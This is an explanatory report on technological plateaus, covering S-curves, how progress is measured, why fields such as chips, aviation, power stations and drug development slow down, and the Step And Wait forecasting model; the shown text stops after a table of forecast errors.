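# Technological plateaus in single fields and across technology as a whole, and whether AI can shorten them

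## What a plateau is and how progress is measured

A technological plateau is a period in which a chosen measure of performance improves much more slowly than it did before, or not at all. Airliner speed is a clear example. The Boeing 707, a mainstay of jet travel in the 1960s, had a specified cruising speed of 525 knots; by 2009 the usual range for airliners was 480 to 510 knots, according to MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* Over much of the same period, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years.

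This report covers three levels that are easy to confuse. A method is one technical approach to a task, such as using a piston engine or a jet engine to propel an aircraft. A field is all the methods that serve the same purpose, such as aircraft propulsion. Technology as a whole is the combined state of all fields, which economists usually track through an economy's productivity.

The speed of piston airliners levelled off early. A table in The Geography of Transport Systems lists the Lockheed Constellation of 1943 at 560 km/h and the Douglas DC-7 of 1953 at 555 km/h. Jet engines then brought a large increase, and the Boeing 707 entered service in 1958 at 897 km/h. The Boeing 787 of 2012 is listed at 902 km/h, almost the same speed. (Published speeds vary with whether a source means cruising or top speed, so the small differences mean little.) Piston aircraft stopped getting faster, jets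 moved the field forward, and then the field stalled too, at least on speed, while technology as a whole kept advancing. Someone who says that progress has stopped may therefore be right about a method but wrong about its field, or right about a field but wrong about technology as a whole.

The definition sets no fixed threshold, because it compares a technology with its own past. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that chip density grew by about 35% a year for nearly half a century. Growth of 1% a year would be a deep plateau for chips, but it is roughly the average improvement in the fuel economy of new jets since 1970.

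### The S-curve

Much of the talk about plateaus rests on the S-curve, a path of performance that rises slowly, then fast, then levels off near a ceiling. The ceiling is the highest performance a method can reach, and physics or the method's own design sets it. Biologists had long used such curves for populations and bacteria before forecasters applied them to machines. The commonest version is the logistic curve:

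P(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here P(t) is performance at time t and L is the ceiling. The midpoint t0 is when performance reaches half the ceiling and is rising fastest. The constant k sets how steep the rise is, and exp means e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of forecasting methods, write the same curve as L / (1 + a·exp(−bt)). The two forms are equal when b = k and a = exp(k·t0).

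Take a method with a ceiling of 100 units, k = 0.2 per year and a midpoint in year 20.

- In year 10, exp(2) is about 7.39, so performance is 100 / 8.39, or 11.9 units.
- In year 20, exp(0) is 1, so performance is 100 / 2, or 50 units.
- In year 30, exp(−2) is about 0.135, so performance is 100 / 1.135, or 88.1 units.

The decades just before and just after the midpoint add 38 units each. The decade after year 30 adds 10, and the one after that adds fewer than 2.

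In percentage terms, the same method slows down from its first day. The logistic curve's growth rate at any moment is k(1 − P/L), which falls from close to 20% a year at the start to 10% at the midpoint and about 2.4% in year 30. The S-curve has a "slow start" only in absolute units, because a large percentage of a very small level is a small gain.

Tsai and colleagues describe another common S-curve, the Gompertz curve, which is steepest at about 37% of its ceiling, while the logistic curve is steepest at 50%. If a technology's yearly gains peak when performance stands at 50 units, the logistic curve implies a ceiling of 100 and the Gompertz curve implies one of about 136. This gap comes entirely from the choice of formula, and real technologies may not follow either curve.

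Richard Foster, of the consulting firm McKinsey, made the performance S-curve a management tool in 1986. Gans, Kearney and colleagues (2020), in *Choosing Technology*, credit him with joining two lines of research, one on how technologies evolve and one on how firms should manage innovation. In Foster's account, a new method improves slowly at first because its developers are still learning and running into dead ends. Once they have learned enough, each unit of research improves performance a lot. Finally the method nears its limits, and each unit of research again adds little. A manager who can locate a method on its curve has some idea when to look for a replacement. Foster drew such curves for artificial hearts, polymer chemicals and tyre cords. He also used the improvement per unit of effort in computer memory chips to forecast that competitive advantage would move from chip makers to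 software makers, and Gans and colleagues write that it did.

They object, though, to treating the curve as a fact of nature, because its shape depends partly on how long developers explore before they start to exploit what they have. Their example is two electric car firms that both relied on lithium-ion batteries. Better Place took the batteries roughly as they were and built stations to swap them. It sold fewer than 1,500 cars and went into liquidation in 2013. Tesla kept working on the technology, and the cost of lithium-ion batteries fell by 90% between 2010 and 2018. Two firms that differed in many other ways are hardly a test of the idea, but they show how a firm could mistake the end of its own progress for the limit of the method.

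### Performance is not adoption

People often confuse this S-curve with another, which plots the share of people or firms that use a technology. That curve goes back to the diffusion model Everett Rogers introduced in 1962. In that model, according to Communications of the ACM, people hear about a technology through their social networks and at some point decide to adopt it. Rogers sorted adopters by how early they do so into innovators, early adopters, a majority, and laggards. In The Open University's *Innovation and the S-curve*, British households that had solar panels by 2015 still count as innovators or early adopters.

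Adoption and performance curves can share a formula, but they level off for unrelated reasons. An adoption curve levels off when almost everyone willing to use the technology already does, which depends on law, finance and policy as much as on engineering. A solar panel's performance curve levels off when engineers can get no more electricity from the same sunlight. Panels could spread to every roof in a country without becoming more efficient, or double in efficiency while hardly anybody bought them. Tsai and colleagues left adoption studies out of their review for this reason, and a flat adoption curve is not evidence of a plateau in the sense used here.

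### The choice of measure

Aviation has plateaued when measured by speed but improved when measured by price. US airlines took in 6.1 cents per passenger-mile on domestic flights in 1960 and 12.1 cents in 2009, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 3-20* (2012). Consumer prices rose about sevenfold over that period, so the 1960 figure is roughly 43 cents in 2009 money. The real price of flying a mile therefore fell by about 72% while aircraft got no faster. These trends are connected, since modern engines burn less fuel partly because they work best at somewhat lower speeds.

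Price is a loose measure of technology, however, because it also moves with wages, taxes, fuel costs and competition. The average US domestic fare in 2025 was $387, 37.3% below the 1995 level after inflation, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *2025 Annual Average Domestic Air Fare Decreases from 2024* (2026). Some of that apparent fall reflects a change in how airlines charge. The figure leaves out optional charges such as baggage fees, and passenger fares fell from 88.5% of airline revenue in 1990 to 73.4% in the first nine months of 2025.

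Fuel burn reflects engineering more directly, but its rate of improvement still depends on how it is measured. Hameed and Rutherford (2025), in *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft*, modelled nearly all the jets delivered since 1970 and used two measures. One is the fuel needed to carry a tonne one kilometre. The other, from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, covers only cruising flight and adjusts for cabin size. The table gives the average yearly change for some of their five-year periods; a minus sign means less fuel.

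| Period | Fuel per tonne-kilometre | ICAO metric |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–84 | −3.4% | −3.1% |
| 1995–99 | −0.2% | −1.1% |
| 2000–04 | +0.2% | −0.7% |
| 2015–19 | −3.5% | −1.4% |
| 2020–24 | +0.4% | −0.4% |

Around 2000, the first column shows a plateau and the second shows slow progress. The mix of aircraft probably explains part of the gap. Small regional jets, which burn a lot of fuel per tonne-kilometre, reached almost 30% of deliveries in the early 2000s.

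The period measured matters just as much. Fuel burn per tonne-kilometre fell by 43% from 1970 to 2024, which looks like steady improvement, but someone measuring only from 1990 to 2005, or from 2020 onward, would report stagnation.

These are also averages over all new deliveries, which can trail the best available aircraft, usually by about a decade according to Hameed and Rutherford. They also assume that each model's fuel burn stays constant throughout its production, so their average can change only when the mix of deliveries changes. The natural measure of progress in the best available performance is the wait, meaning the time between one record and the next. A long wait need not occur in the same years as a flat average.

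### Years or effort

Foster plotted performance against research effort, meaning the people, machines and money that go into improving a technology. Most charts of progress plot performance against time instead. The same technology can show a plateau on one kind of chart and steady progress on the other.

Suppose each 10% improvement in a technology takes twice as much work as the one before, and the first takes 100 researchers a year. If the industry doubles its staff every year, to 200, then 400, then 800, performance rises 10% a year, and a chart of performance against time shows no slowdown. A chart of performance against effort flattens sharply, because the fourth improvement took eight times as much work as the first. If the staff had stayed at 100, the four improvements would have taken one, two, four and eight years. Ideas are equally hard to find in both cases, and progress is slower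 in the second only because the staff doesn't grow.

Chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but Bloom and colleagues found that sustaining this rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. The yearly growth figures alone don't show that increase in effort.

A technology can also stop improving because people have stopped working on it, even when it could still get much better. Only four new jet types entered service between 2020 and 2024, down from 17 in the previous five years. Flat performance in those years is therefore weak evidence of how much better a new design could be.

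Economists separate the two using research productivity, the rate of improvement divided by the research effort that produced it. In the imaginary technology, 100 researchers first deliver 10% a year, or 0.1 percentage points each. Three years later, 800 researchers deliver the same 10%, or 0.0125 points each. Research productivity has fallen by a factor of eight, while the rate of progress has stayed the same. Bloom and colleagues estimate the decline in research productivity for chips at about 6.8% a year.

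This definition sets a demanding standard because it measures improvement in percentages. Suppose 100 researchers add 10 units of performance every year. That is a 10% gain when performance stands at 100 and a 5% gain when it stands at 200, so their research productivity has halved even though they add as much as before in absolute terms. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentages are a sensible choice for economic questions because living standards also grow in percentages. But research productivity on this definition can fall even when researchers are as good at their jobs as before and discover just as much.

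### Measuring technology as a whole

No single unit measures progress in jets, chips and antibiotics, so economists use total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. When an economy produces more with the same workers and machines, the most likely explanation is better technology.

Statisticians calculate total factor productivity growth by subtracting the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of total costs, from the growth of output. In 2025, output in US private business outside farming grew by 2.6%, capital input by 2.7% and labour input by 1.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026). Capital had a weight of a little over a third, so combined inputs grew by 1.7%. Subtracting this from output growth gives 0.9%, but the published figure is 0.8% because it is calculated from unrounded numbers.

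Total factor productivity is the remainder after this subtraction, and it includes more than technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook also lists better management, economies of scale and the movement of resources to more efficient uses. Total factor productivity could therefore rise for a while without any new inventions. It could also miss improvements that people care about. An airline that carries the same passengers with fewer staff and aircraft raises the figure directly. But passengers' time is not among the inputs, so a faster airliner would raise the figure only to the extent that statisticians counted a shorter flight as a better product.

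## Why progress in a single field slows

Progress in a field can slow because a method nears a physical limit, because a technology's parts are so interdependent that changing one disturbs the rest, because new ideas take more work to find, or because companies and researchers put their effort elsewhere. These causes often overlap, and any of them can produce the same flat line on a chart, but they call for different remedies. Adding researchers can help when ideas are hard to find, but it can't change the physical limits of a material such as silicon.

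### A physical limit: processor clock speed

A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. For decades this number rose so fast that old programs sped up every year without anyone rewriting them. Intel's chips reached 2 gigahertz (GHz), or two billion steps a second, in August 2001. If the trend up to 2003 had continued, they would have reached 10 GHz by early 2005, according to Sutter's *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2004). But in autumn 2004 Intel's chips were still below 4 GHz, and the company abandoned its plans for a 4 GHz model.

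Until then, engineers could raise clock speeds with little drawback by making transistors smaller. Robert Dennard and colleagues explained why in 1974. Suppose engineers reduce a transistor's voltage and all its dimensions by a factor of 1.4.

- About twice as many transistors fit into the same area, since 1.4 × 1.4 is about 2.
- Each transistor switches about 1.4 times as fast.
- Each switch uses about 1/2.7 of the energy. The energy depends on capacitance (the charge a circuit stores per volt), which falls by a factor of 1.4, and on the square of the voltage, which falls by a factor of 2.

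If a chip has twice as many transistors, and each switches 1.4 times as often but uses 1/2.7 as much energy per switch, the chip does much more work while giving off about the same heat as before.

This bargain depended on lowering the voltage, and the voltage couldn't keep falling. A transistor blocks current with an energy barrier, but heat always gives some electrons enough energy to leak across. The height of the barrier is called the threshold voltage. Lowering it by 100 millivolts increases the leakage about tenfold, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). With thresholds around 800 millivolts, the leakage was too small to matter. At 300 millivolts it would be 100,000 times larger. Shrinking the transistor doesn't help, because the spread of electron energies depends on temperature, not transistor size.

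Leakage began to affect whole chips' power use in the early 2000s, and chipmakers then almost stopped lowering voltages. With a fixed voltage, the energy per switch falls by a factor of only 1.4 per generation. A chip with twice the transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often, then gives off about twice as much heat from the same area. Air cooling can remove about 130 watts from a processor, and the fastest ones were already near that level. This limited the speed of silicon chips that were practical to cool. Sutter noted that Intel had faster samples in its laboratory, but they needed cooling equipment that nobody would want in an office.

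Physics explains only part of the stall. Designers had also been raising clock speeds wastefully, by splitting each instruction into more and shorter stages so that each step of the clock did less work. Intel's 80386 processor of 1985 used two stages and a late Pentium 4 used more than 30, according to *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors built by Stanford's VLSI Research Group. If clock speeds had risen only as fast as transistor speeds, they would have reached about 500 megahertz, a quarter of what Intel achieved in 2001. The National Research Council cites a comparison in which a Pentium 4 was about six times as fast as the older Intel 486 in the same manufacturing technology but used 23 times the power. When power became scarce, designers went back to fewer stages. Transistors kept getting faster after 2000, which is good evidence that heat, not switching speed, stopped clock speeds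 from rising.

Computers kept improving because transistor counts kept growing. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Doubling the transistors in a single core had made it only about 50% faster, while two cores can do twice the work if the software can divide it between them. Slower cores also use less energy for the same work. Across Intel's designs from the 486 to the Pentium 4, power use rose roughly in proportion to performance^1.73. If the same relation held for slower versions of one core, two cores at half speed would match the original's performance with about 60% of the power.

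Semiconductor Engineering's *a decade at the ceiling* compares a Pentium 4 from 2004 with a four-core Intel chip from 2014. The newer chip's clock was only marginally faster, but it had eleven times as many transistors and a power rating of 88 watts instead of 115. In January 2026, Intel's *Performance Index* listed an 86-core processor with a base clock of 2.0 GHz, a speed Intel first reached in August 2001. A single core on this chip can run at up to 4.8 GHz for a while. Intel says the chip performs up to 61% better than an earlier 60-core model on work that uses all the cores.

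Programs that can't be divided have gained much less. The National Research Council estimated that the performance of a single processor grew about 100-fold per decade before 2004 and expected it to grow only about twofold per decade afterwards. But its chart used clock speed as a stand-in for performance, which makes the break look sharper than it was. *CPU DB* adjusts for clock speed and on-chip memory and still shows single cores improving with each generation. Some of that improvement came from software. Scores on one standard test, Libquantum, rose 18-fold on unchanged hardware because compilers, the programs that translate code into processor instructions, got better at that task.

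### Complexity: when one change disturbs the rest

A technology can also stall far from any physical limit if its parts depend too much on each other. A more powerful aircraft engine may need a stronger wing, which adds weight and so requires more thrust. Engineers then have to improve several things at once, and most attempts make something worse.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, turned this idea into a simple model. A technology has n components, and its total cost is the sum of their costs. Changing a component affects d components, counting itself. Each attempt to innovate then has four steps:

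1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components that it affects.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
4. Keep the new costs if they add up to less than the old ones. Otherwise, discard them all.

In a simple example, a single component has no links, so d is 1, and each attempt draws a new cost that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 0.1, one attempt in 10 beats it, and a successful attempt halves the cost on average. At 0.05, only one attempt in 20 succeeds. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the one before, and the cost falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

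Links make success much rarer. Suppose that three components change together and their costs currently add up to 0.1. Three new random costs add up to less than that only about once in 6,000 attempts. If the sum halves, success becomes eight times less likely again, because the probability depends on the cube of the sum. After many attempts t, the total cost C follows a power law:

C(t) ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

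The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and γ measures how rare cheap versions of a component are. A higher γ means improvements are harder to find. In the examples above, γ is 1. The table shows what the formula implies.

| γd | Fall in cost when attempts double | Attempts needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times as many |
| 2 | 29% | 4 times as many |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times as many |
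| 5 | 13% | 32 times as many |

The row for γd = 3 is close to the pattern in real industries, where costs often fall by about 20% each time cumulative production doubles. This agreement is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody has measured γ independently and a suitable value can fit almost any rate. More surprisingly, the exponent does not depend on the number of components, so a machine with a thousand loosely connected parts can, in the long run, improve faster than one with ten tightly connected parts.

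Progress in this model never stops completely, but its pace depends on how many attempts people make each year. With γd = 3 and the same number of attempts every year, each halving of cost takes about eight times as long as the one before, so the curve soon looks flat. If total attempts double every year, the cost halves every three years indefinitely.

In real designs, some components also have many more links than others. Engineers can improve a component by changing it directly or by changing another component that affects it. In the long run, how fast a component improves depends on the easiest of these changes, the one that affects the fewest components. The whole technology improves only as fast as its slowest component. McNerney and colleagues define design complexity as the number of components affected by the easiest change that can improve this slowest component, and this number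 replaces d in the formula.

One of their simulated designs, with seven components, shows the effect of such a bottleneck. Improving component 7 always means changing at least four components at once, while each of the others can be improved by changing no more than two. The other six become cheap fairly quickly, and component 7 soon makes up almost the entire cost. The total then hardly moves, because nearly every attempt to improve component 7 fails. When an attempt succeeds, the total drops sharply. With γ = 1, a success cuts component 7's cost to about a fifth on average, and the components that changed with it can get cheaper again through easier changes. But cutting the cost to a fifth makes the next success 5⁴, or 625, times less likely, so the total stays nearly flat for long stretches between sudden falls.

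If a design has four components that are equally slow to improve, their improvements come at different times and partly average out, so the total cost falls quite smoothly. A long flat stretch is therefore weaker evidence that progress has ended when one component dominates the cost than when several share it.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that engineers try changes at random and learn nothing from earlier attempts, while real engineers use science and experience to choose what to try. It also keeps the links between components fixed, although a redesign can remove them. McNerney and colleagues suggest that fewer links could speed up a technology's long-run improvement.

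Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the central prediction on 27 technologies, whose performance improved by between 3% and 65% a year. They couldn't map the links inside every product, so they counted six word stems in about 100 highly cited patents for each technology. These stems, including "prevent", "undesir-" and "overcom-", often signal that one part is causing trouble for another. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so this measure accounts for about 31% of the variation in rates. Aircraft patents had the most of these words, and CT scanner patents had the fewest.

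Word counts are a crude measure of how many links a technology has between its parts. Aircraft patents, for example, might mention failure and prevention often because crashes kill people. The comparison also uses average rates of improvement across technologies, so it doesn't test whether bottlenecks cause stalls. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, argue that these rates also depend on how strongly performance responds when designers change a key dimension, such as making a transistor smaller, which may explain some of the remaining variation.

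Both papers take a plausible engineering explanation for the pattern from the engineer Daniel Whitney. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate one part from the next. Engines and other machines handle a lot of power, so their parts have to match each other to pass it on efficiently, and they produce side effects such as waste heat. Limits on weight and space also force single parts to do several jobs.

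The first American coal-fired power stations, in the 1880s, turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. Average efficiency reached 32–34% by about 1960 and then stayed there for half a century, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010). The steam cycle in a typical modern design could convert at most about 46% of the energy. Losses in the boiler, turbine and other equipment leave about 70% of that, or 32% of the energy in the coal.

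Improving any single stage would add little to the plant's efficiency. The boiler passes on 87% of its energy, and each of the other stages passes on 92–97%. Even a feed pump that used no power would raise the plant's efficiency only from about 32% to 34%. Larger gains need hotter steam at higher pressure, and plants whose boiler, pipes and turbine can withstand it cost more to build. Yet some American plants reached 40% in the 1960s, and average efficiency in Europe and Japan kept rising, so a physical limit did not cause the American plateau. McNerney and colleagues think it probably reflects a balance between fuel and construction costs.

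Their cost figures show a bottleneck more clearly. The cost of coal-fired electricity fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970 after inflation, and over half of the fall came from better efficiency. But engineers at a power station can't control the price of coal, which has fluctuated for more than a century without a long-term trend. Even if plants became much cheaper to build, the price of coal would limit how far the cost of electricity could fall, as component 7 does in the simulation.

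Construction also became more expensive. The cost per kilowatt of capacity fell by about 80% between 1908 and 1970, then doubled by 1987. New pollution rules explain part of the increase. Equipment that removes sulphur added about 15% to the cost of a plant, and pollution controls also made plants more complicated and slower to build. The cause of much of the rest is unclear. Cost per kilowatt also overstates the technology's decline, because it doesn't count cleaner air as an improvement.

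### Ideas that become harder to find

A field can slow down while it still has plenty of room to improve, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first and each later one takes more work. This is the usual explanation for the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured for chips.

The economist Benjamin Jones proposed a further reason in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Researchers have to learn what others have already discovered before they can add to it. As knowledge accumulates, they can study for longer or specialise more narrowly. Longer study leaves fewer years for research, and narrower specialists need larger teams to solve the same problem. New ideas could therefore take more research effort even if the supply of good ones never ran out.

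Jones found that American inventors were becoming older at their first patent, more specialised and more likely to work in teams. His *Age and Great Invention* (2010) estimated that Nobel Prize winners and famous inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its start. They didn't make up for this by being more productive later in their careers. Someone who starts contributing at 31 instead of 23 and works until 65 loses about a fifth of their productive career.

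These trends fit the theory but have other possible causes. Universities and employers may demand longer training than the work requires, and funders may favour older scientists or larger teams. The theory also seems at first to conflict with Jones's finding that inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge weren't noticeably older at their first patent, although they were more specialised and worked in bigger teams. Jones's explanation is that people choose between fields, which evens out training time, and cope with a deeper field by learning a narrower part of it.

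#### New drugs and Eroom's law

Drug development is the best-known case of rising research costs. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of industry research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of around 80-fold after inflation. They called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip.

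Halving every nine years is a fall of about 7% a year, close to the rate that Bloom and colleagues found for chips. But the measures differ. Chip research had to deliver a constant percentage improvement, while drug research took ever more money just to deliver a constant number of new products. However, a count of approvals gives a cure the same weight as a minor variation on an existing pill.

The decline is puzzling because the tools improved over the same period. DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster after the 1970s, and new methods in the 1980s and 1990s let a chemist make roughly 800 times as many candidate molecules a year. Scannell and colleagues doubted that a shortage of easy discoveries alone could explain the decline and proposed four other causes.

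"Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency" calls one cause of the decline the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles' whole catalogue and the old recordings were free. Drug companies face a similar problem because effective old medicines remain available as cheap generics. A new ulcer drug is worth less when the last one already works, even if it is no harder to discover. This problem can therefore arise even when a field has not run out of easy ideas.

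Regulation may also have slowed drug development. After the thalidomide disaster, a 1962 American law required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Regulators tend to add requirements after each scandal and seldom remove them, which makes trials larger and slower. These trials also prevent harm and identify drugs that don't work, so part of the extra cost pays for better evidence, which the number of approvals doesn't measure.

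The other two concern how companies do research. Companies may have added staff and projects simply because earlier drugs had been so profitable. They may also have relied too heavily on testing huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, instead of older methods that looked for effects in whole animals. If a laboratory test poorly predicts results in patients, running it faster mostly produces more bad candidates. Scannell and Bosley modeled this in *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) and found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test and the results in patients could matter as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of molecules tested.

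The data can't show how much each cause contributed, because all the causes pushed in the same direction for decades. The test quality argument best explains why such large gains in laboratory speed had so little effect. The Beatles argument explains why companies stopped developing drugs for some diseases that already had good treatments, but it works less well for diseases such as Alzheimer's, where new drugs had few effective rivals and still failed.

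The decline in new drugs per dollar of research stopped around 2010. US regulators approved 21 new drugs that year, 59 in 2018 and 50 in 2024. Research spending also grew, so approvals per dollar rose less than approvals did. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Eroom's Law*, credited better information about which biological targets cause disease, a move towards diseases with few existing treatments, and more flexible regulators. The turn came too early for AI to have caused it. Part of the recovery also came from a shift towards drugs for rare diseases, which made up more than half of approvals in 2018. These drugs often need smaller trials and help fewer people. Even so, the end of a 60-year decline is hard to explain if the field was simply running out of ideas.

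### Effort that goes elsewhere

Progress on one measure also stops when people no longer want to pay for it. Airliners have cruised at about 900 km/h since the Boeing 707, although engineers have known how to build much faster ones since the 1960s. From 1976 until 2003, Concorde carried about 100 passengers per flight across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound. When British Airways and Air France retired it, the top speed available to airline passengers fell by more than half.

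Supersonic flight is expensive because drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, which is about 1,060 km/h at cruising height. Concorde burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. It also produced a sonic boom, and in 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land, which ruled out most of the routes that might have made the aircraft profitable. Airlines had taken out more than 70 options to buy Concorde, but most dropped them in the early 1970s, and only 14 aircraft entered regular service.

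Manufacturers worked instead on what airlines would buy, such as jets that burned less fuel. The speed plateau is therefore a choice made under physical constraints, and it could change if they did. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the US aviation regulator to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. If airlines then bought supersonic aircraft, it would confirm that rules and demand had been holding speed back, but if they still didn't buy them, fuel costs would look like the larger obstacle.

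Engineers can shift their effort away from a method even while demand for what it produces keeps growing. Clayton Christensen, a business scholar at Harvard, studied this shift among disk-drive makers in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). A disk drive stores data as magnetic marks on a spinning disk, and a small component called a head reads and writes the marks. The number of bits stored per square inch rose by about 34% a year across the industry.

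Several types of head and disk coating contributed to this growth, and the gains from each eventually seemed to level off. But firms using the same type of component reached that plateau at very different densities, in some cases almost ten times apart. At 34% a year, the industry takes about eight years to increase density tenfold. Firms that gave up early therefore abandoned components that others went on improving for years.

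Christensen argued that a forecast of maturity could itself cause the stall. If a firm's engineers decide that their current disk-drive heads are near the limit, the firm may move its best people to a replacement. The old heads then stop improving, which seems to confirm the forecast, even though a rival that keeps working on them may improve them much further. Firms that switched quickly to new components gained no clear strategic advantage over those that kept improving old ones.

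Part of the gap could also come from differences in skill or in the rest of the drive, because density depends on how well the head, disk and electronics work together. Still, the study shows that one firm's plateau is poor evidence that a method has reached its limit. It also shows that a method can stall without holding back its field, since recording density kept rising whichever components firms used.

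### Telling the causes apart

The most useful evidence is what happened to research effort during the plateau, followed by whether anyone else did better with the same method.

| Cause | Research effort | Performance of other firms or countries | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Stays high or rises, then moves away | All stall at about the same level | Theory predicts a ceiling near the observed level |
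| Complexity | Stays high or rises | Those with simpler or redesigned products do better | Parts improve separately but the whole doesn't; gains come in rare jumps |
| Harder ideas | Rises | All need more effort for each gain | Larger teams and longer training, with no known ceiling nearby |
| Effort elsewhere | Falls | Some go much further | Better versions exist but few people buy them; other measures improve |

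Effort figures alone are enough to identify only the last cause with any confidence, because all the others are compatible with rising effort and flat performance. Theory helps distinguish a physical limit from a shortage of ideas. Engineers could calculate how current leakage would grow as they lowered a chip's voltage, and every manufacturer faced the same problem within a few years. Nobody has a comparable calculation for how many useful drugs remain to be found.

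Complexity is harder to recognise from outside, because rare jumps in progress could also come from luck or irregular funding. A better test is whether progress speeds up, with the same staff and budget, after designers separate two parts that used to depend on each other. If it does, that dependence was probably part of the problem.

One cause of a slowdown can also lead to another, so it matters when effort is measured. Heat stopped the rise in clock speed around 2004, and chip designers then moved to multiple cores and shorter pipelines. Clock speed grew slowly after that partly because designers had new priorities. Someone who looked only at effort in 2010 might conclude that the industry had lost interest in faster clocks, and miss that in 2003 it was trying hard and running into the limit.

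## Whether progress follows S-curves, and how plateaus end

If progress follows an S-curve, a method that has slowed near its ceiling can't improve much more, so a late plateau looks final. Researchers who have checked this against long performance records mostly reject the S-curve as a general rule, but disagree about what should replace it. Some find that progress comes in jumps separated by years of standstill, while others find exponential growth, in which performance rises by roughly the same percentage every year for decades.

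### Flat stretches and jumps

In a 2005 study of 14 technologies in four markets, the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found that performance mostly rose in steps, with little improvement between them, rather than along a single S-curve. They define a technology by its scientific principle, so incandescent bulbs and LEDs count as two technologies although both produce light. They measure each technology's performance by the best product on sale, using the attribute that matters most to buyers, which for lamps is light per watt.

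A technology can look as if it has reached the top of its S-curve just before a large improvement, as gas-discharge lighting did. Gas-discharge lamps, which include fluorescent tubes, pass a current through gas at low pressure. They were more efficient than existing lamps when they were introduced, but then they stopped improving. Arc-discharge lamps, which form an electric arc in gas at high pressure, improved every few years and overtook them. Sood and Tellis (2010) report in *Demystifying Disruption* that after almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas discharge back in the lead.

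Such comebacks are unusual. Among 36 technologies in seven markets, Sood and Tellis counted four cases in which the lead changed hands more than once, two in lighting and two in computer memory. Similarly, in computer monitors, LCD screens first passed cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, tubes regained the lead for a few years, and LCDs passed them for good in 2001. A field's plateau can end because the stalled method suddenly improves or because another method overtakes it. About 55% of the 36 technologies overtook the leading one at some point.

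### The Step And Wait model

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. The model holds performance constant until the next step, and it predicts how large that step will be and how long it will take to arrive. Both quantities come from gamma distributions, a flexible family of probability distributions for positive numbers. Their expected values are:

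Expected step = M × a × exp(r × wait before the step + other factors)

Expected wait = K × b × exp(s × size of the last step + other factors)

M and K are the same for every technology, while a and b describe the usual size of a given technology's steps and the usual wait between them. The constants r and s allow longer waits to go with larger steps, but don't require it. The other factors include the technology's age and the number of rival technologies.

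Many technologies have taken only a few steps, which is too little history to estimate a and b well, so the model combines each technology's history with those of all the others. In the simplest case, with K = 1 and no other factors, the predicted wait is (c + the sum of past waits) / (d + the number of past waits), where c and d come from the whole group. Suppose c is 10 and d is 2. A new technology then has a predicted wait of 10 / 2, or 5 years. If its first two steps take 12 and 14 years, the prediction becomes (10 + 26) / (2 + 2), or 9 years. After eight waits averaging 13 years, it rises to (10 + 104) / (2 + 8), or 11.4 years, because the technology's own record now has more weight in the formula.

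Sood and colleagues fitted the model to 804 technology-years of data (a technology-year is one technology observed for one year) from 25 technologies in six markets. The table gives the average waits and steps that the model predicts for some of them.

| Technology | Introduced | Average wait | Effect of an average step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incandescent lamps | 1879 | 19.7 years | × 1.12 |
| Gas-discharge lamps | 1932 | 14.0 years | × 1.31 |
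| LEDs | 1965 | 3.6 years | × 1.40 |
| Magnetic storage | 1937 | 1.3 years | × 1.42 |
| Optical storage | 1982 | 10.8 years | × 3.6 |
| Copper and aluminium data cables | 1962 | 5.2 years | × 11.8 |

A five-year standstill would be remarkable in magnetic storage and perfectly ordinary in gas-discharge lighting.

To test the model, Sood and colleagues set aside the last five years of each series and predicted them from the earlier data. Every forecast began at the last known value, so the forecasts differed only in how much change they predicted. The table shows the median error across technologies in natural-log units, where an error of 0.20 means missing by about 22%.

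| Forecast | Without other factors | With other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | not applicable |
| Logistic curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Gompertz curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential curve | 0.45 | 0.30 |

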